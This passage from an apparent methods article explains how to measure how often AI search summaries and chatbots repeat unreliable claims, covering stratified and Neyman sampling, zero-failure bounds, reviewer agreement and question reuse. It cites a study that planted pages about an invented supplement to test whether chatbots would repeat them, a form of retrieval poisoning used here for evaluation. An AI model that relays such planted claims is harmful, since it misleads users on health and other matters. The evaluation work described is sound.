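Unusual wordings allow a tighter comparison, because the evaluator can ask about the same subject in common and rare words. Any consistent difference in the results must come from the wording. But a chatbot that rewrites questions before searching may turn both versions into the same query, so a small difference wouldn't show that rare subjects are safe.

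Invented terms take the most money and work. Guerra and colleagues spent $1,080 on their study and held three hour-long meetings to choose among their ideas. They say it would be hard to go far beyond 56 voids because each one takes so much manual work. Invented terms also all belong in one cell of the grid, the one for rare questions with no reliable pages. Few real searches concern a newly planted hoax, yet if the evaluator in the hypothetical example used the 31 percent success rate of Guerra and colleagues' planted pages for the whole rare stratum, the estimated overall failure rate would more than double, from 2.6 to about 5.5 percent.

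### Dividing 1,000 questions among the strata

After defining the strata, the evaluator has to decide how many questions to take from each. If the budget covers 1,000 questions, proportional sampling takes 600 common, 250 middle and 150 rare ones, in line with each stratum's share of traffic.

The standard error shows how far the estimated failure rate would typically be from the true one by chance. Each answer either fails or doesn't, so the standard deviation within a stratum is $S_h = \sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$. With $n_h$ questions from each stratum, the standard error of the overall rate is:

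$$SE = \sqrt{\sum_h \frac{W_h^2 S_h^2}{n_h}}$$

Under proportional sampling, this gives:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.60^2(0.004975)}{600} + \frac{0.25^2(0.0196)}{250} + \frac{0.15^2(0.1056)}{150}} \approx 0.0049$$

That is 0.49 percentage points. The last term, for the rare stratum, makes up two-thirds of the sum under the square root, so the evaluator should sample more questions from that stratum.

One more question in a stratum reduces the total under the square root by about $W_h^2S_h^2/n_h^2$. As long as this reduction is larger in one stratum than in another, moving a question to the first will help. The best division is therefore the one where the reduction is equal everywhere, which requires $n_h$ to be proportional to $W_hS_h$. Jerzy Neyman proved a version of this result in 1934, according to *Neyman Allocation, only exact* (2020). The formula for a total of $n$ questions, as given in SAS's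 *The SURVEYSELECT Procedure*, a manual for statistical software, is:

$$n_h = n\,\frac{W_hS_h}{\sum_i W_iS_i}$$

| Stratum | $W_h$ | $S_h$ | $W_hS_h$ | Proportional sample | Neyman sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.60 | 0.071 | 0.042 | 600 | 336 |
| Middle | 0.25 | 0.140 | 0.035 | 250 | 278 |
| Rare | 0.15 | 0.325 | 0.049 | 150 | 386 |

With these sample sizes, the formula for the standard error simplifies to:

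$$SE = \frac{\sum_h W_hS_h}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{0.126}{\sqrt{1000}} \approx 0.0040$$

The standard error falls from 0.49 to 0.40 percentage points. Proportional sampling would need almost 1,500 questions to do as well. The standard error for the rare stratum alone falls even more, from 2.7 to 1.7 points.

The evaluator must then weight the results, because a Neyman sample contains far more rare questions than ordinary traffic does. About 54 of the 1,000 answers would fail, but the unweighted failure rate of 5.4 percent would be double the true rate.

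The formula uses failure rates that the evaluator doesn't know yet, but rough guesses are good enough. Taking a third of the questions from each stratum requires no guesses and also gives a standard error of about 0.40 points in this example. *Optimizing a mixed allocation* studies compromises between proportional and Neyman sampling and proves that precision changes little near the best one. In this example, a compromise halfway between the two gives a standard error of 0.42 points.

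Mistakes in the traffic weights are more serious. Suppose the true weights were 45, 20 and 35 percent. The rare stratum's weight would then be in the range of search volume that Google's privacy thresholds removed, and the overall failure rate would be 4.8 percent instead of 2.6. This difference is more than five times the standard error, and testing more questions wouldn't reduce it.

### When a test finds no failures

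A test of common queries may well find no failures even if the filter sometimes fails on them. If the true failure rate were 0.5 percent, there would be about a 19 percent chance that all 336 common queries in the Neyman sample would pass. When none fail, the evaluator should report an upper bound on the failure rate, rather than zero.

If the true failure rate is $p$, the probability of no failures in $n$ independent questions is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, is the one that makes this probability 5 percent:

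$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so:

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, a product that passes all 300 questions could still fail about 1 percent of the time. Showing that its failure rate is below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 questions without a failure.

The rule requires independent questions. Asking 30 questions ten times each also produces 300 answers, but if the same questions tend to fail every time, the limit is closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent.

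The pages that Guerra and colleagues left on new, unsubmitted sites appeared in none of 135 answers. But there were only 15 pages, and an exact calculation for 15 trials shows that up to 18 percent of such pages might still get into at least one answer. Applying the rule to the 135 answers would wrongly put the limit at about 2 percent.

### Judging answers that nobody has checked

An evaluator who wants to include unchecked claims has to establish the facts independently. Checking a claim about a village library may take one phone call. Checking a claim about a supplement could mean searching medical databases and asking the relevant regulator, and there may still be no answer.

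Before looking at the chatbot's answer, the evaluator should therefore record whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it, or is insufficient. If it's insufficient, a confident "yes" or "no" should fail, even if it later proves correct. An answer that gives the claim and explains that only the seller makes it should pass.

An evaluation should report the number of mixed answers separately. NPR labeled an answer "muddled" if it met some but not all of the conditions for a debunk, and counted it as a failure. That is defensible for a false story that NewsGuard had already investigated, but on an unchecked claim, the same rule could penalize a chatbot for being appropriately unsure.

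Two people should judge each answer without knowing which product wrote it. Two people who judged results pages for Robertson and colleagues had a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each had marked half of the pages as bad, they would have agreed on 86.5 percent of them. These were the pages about which the models made their most confident predictions, so ordinary rare queries may be harder to judge.

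Even occasional reviewer mistakes can distort a low failure rate. Suppose reviewers wrongly fail 1 percent of good answers. The common stratum's failure rate would appear to be 1.5 percent instead of 0.5, while the rare stratum's would rise only from 12 to about 13 percent. The rare stratum's rate would then look about 9 times as high as the common stratum's instead of 24 times. Reviewers should recheck every apparent failure among common questions, which takes little time because there are so few.

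Grading the answers with a language model is much faster, and Oumi did this for its thousands of searches. The Miami Herald article warns that the grader can make mistakes too. On rare subjects, it may make the same mistakes as the product under test, because models from different companies tend to lack the same knowledge. A grader that searched the web for Ulvexa would also find the promoters' pages and might mark a dangerous answer as correct.

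If checking an answer by hand costs more in some strata than in others, the evaluator should make $n_h$ proportional to $W_hS_h/\sqrt{c_h}$, where $c_h$ is the cost of one question in stratum $h$. (*Neyman Allocation, only exact* divides by the cost itself, but minimizing the standard error on a fixed budget gives the square root.) If a rare answer costs four times as much to check as any other, the budget for the Neyman sample above would be better spent on about 522 common, 432 middle and 301 rare questions, which would reduce the standard error from 0.40 to 0.38 points.

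### Asking the same question again

Google's AI summaries can answer a query correctly and then get it wrong seconds later, according to the Miami Herald. Running a query once can't show whether it always fails or only fails occasionally. A 12 percent failure rate could mean that 12 percent of queries fail every time, or that every query fails 12 percent of the time. In the second case, asking again would often help the user.

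Repeated answers add much less information than new questions do. If $\rho$ is the correlation between answers to the same question, then $N$ answers, with $m$ for each question, are worth about this many independent ones:

$$\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Guerra and colleagues had nine answers about each void and estimated that differences between the voids accounted for 37 percent of the remaining variation in success. If we use this as $\rho$, their 504 answers were worth roughly 130 independent ones. This is an approximation, because their model measured the variation on a different scale (log-odds) and after adjusting for factors such as hosting.

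With the same correlation, 1,000 answers to 200 questions would give about as much information as 400 independent answers. An evaluator with a fixed budget should therefore ask as many different questions as possible and repeat only a random subset to measure how much answers to the same question vary.

The timing of the runs also affects what they measure. Guerra and colleagues repeated their questions every day until each chatbot's outcomes were more than 80 percent stable from one run to the next, which took 25 days. Waiting is a fair test of a page that has had time to spread, but it would miss most of a breaking-news void, which may last only hours.

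Search results also change over longer periods. In data that Robertson and colleagues collected, only about 36 percent of the links Google returned for a query in October 2023 still appeared in March 2024. Evaluators should save the cited pages along with the answers so that others can later check whether an answer matched its sources.

### Test questions wear out

After NPR showed Microsoft the queries on which Bing's AI summaries had failed, Bing stopped producing summaries for them. Google also said it had updated some responses. Anyone who repeated NPR's test with the same questions would probably get better results, even if the products were no better at handling false stories in general.

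A Guardian health investigation had a similar effect. In January 2026, Google removed some AI summaries after the newspaper found that they gave misleading information about liver tests, according to the Irish Examiner's *Google removes some AI summaries after users’ health put at risk*. TechSpot reported that slightly different wordings still produced summaries, including "lft reference range", where "lft" stands for liver function tests. Within hours, those summaries had gone too, and in some cases the top result was the Guardian's own article, according to iAfrica.

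Publishing a test can therefore lead the company to fix the particular questions in it, and can also add a reliable page to the search results. Ulvexa is now a poor test question because a search for the name could turn up the paper by Guerra and colleagues, in which they explain that the supplement is imaginary.

Google said in 2024 that it makes changes that help with many queries, including new ones, rather than just fixing queries one by one. An evaluator can test this by withholding some of the failed questions. Suppose a test finds 60 failures, and the evaluator tells the company about 30 of them, chosen at random. A month later, 3 of the disclosed questions still fail, compared with 24 of the 30 withheld. The company has mostly fixed the questions it was shown. If both groups had improved equally, a broader change would be more likely.

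The evaluator needs the undisclosed failures for this comparison because some questions that failed once will pass the next time by chance. Without them, the evaluator might credit the company for improvements that would have happened anyway.

Questions can't stay completely secret, since the company receives every query that an evaluator enters. So regularly writing new questions from the same templates is safer than reusing a fixed set. For example, the evaluator could draw a different set of 200 villages each year.

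A missing AI summary also shouldn't count as a correct answer. It may protect people from one bad answer, but they could still click on the page that answer would have come from. The evaluator should record missing summaries separately and check the ordinary links.

### What to report

A report should give enough detail for readers to recalculate the overall rate with their own weights. The table shows an example for the invented evaluation, in which 54 of the 1,000 answers failed.

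| What to state | Entry for the invented evaluation |
|---|---|
| Target | Share of all searches whose answer presents an unreliable claim without a warning |
| Failures in each stratum | Common, 2 of 336; middle, 6 of 278; rare, 46 of 386 |
| Weighted failure rate | 2.7%, with a 95% interval from 1.9% to 3.5% |
| Weights and their source | 60%, 25% and 15%, from the company's own logs |
| Result with other weights | 4.9% if the weights are 45%, 20% and 35% |
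| Supply of reliable pages | Failures among questions with many, few and no reliable pages |
| Source of the questions | How many came from logs, directives, databases, rewordings and invented terms |
| Judging | Two reviewers, their agreement, and the number of muddled or missing answers |
| Repeated runs | 1,000 distinct questions, 100 of them asked five times |
| Conditions | Product, version, dates, location, language and whether web search was on |
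| Disclosure | Which questions the company had seen before the test |

The interval covers only chance variation in which questions the evaluator drew, not error from wrong weights, mistakes in judging, or a source of questions that misses part of the tail.

An evaluator who can't justify any set of traffic weights should publish the rates for each stratum and leave out the overall figure. Google, or any other company that considers the questions unrepresentative, could then supply weights from its own logs.
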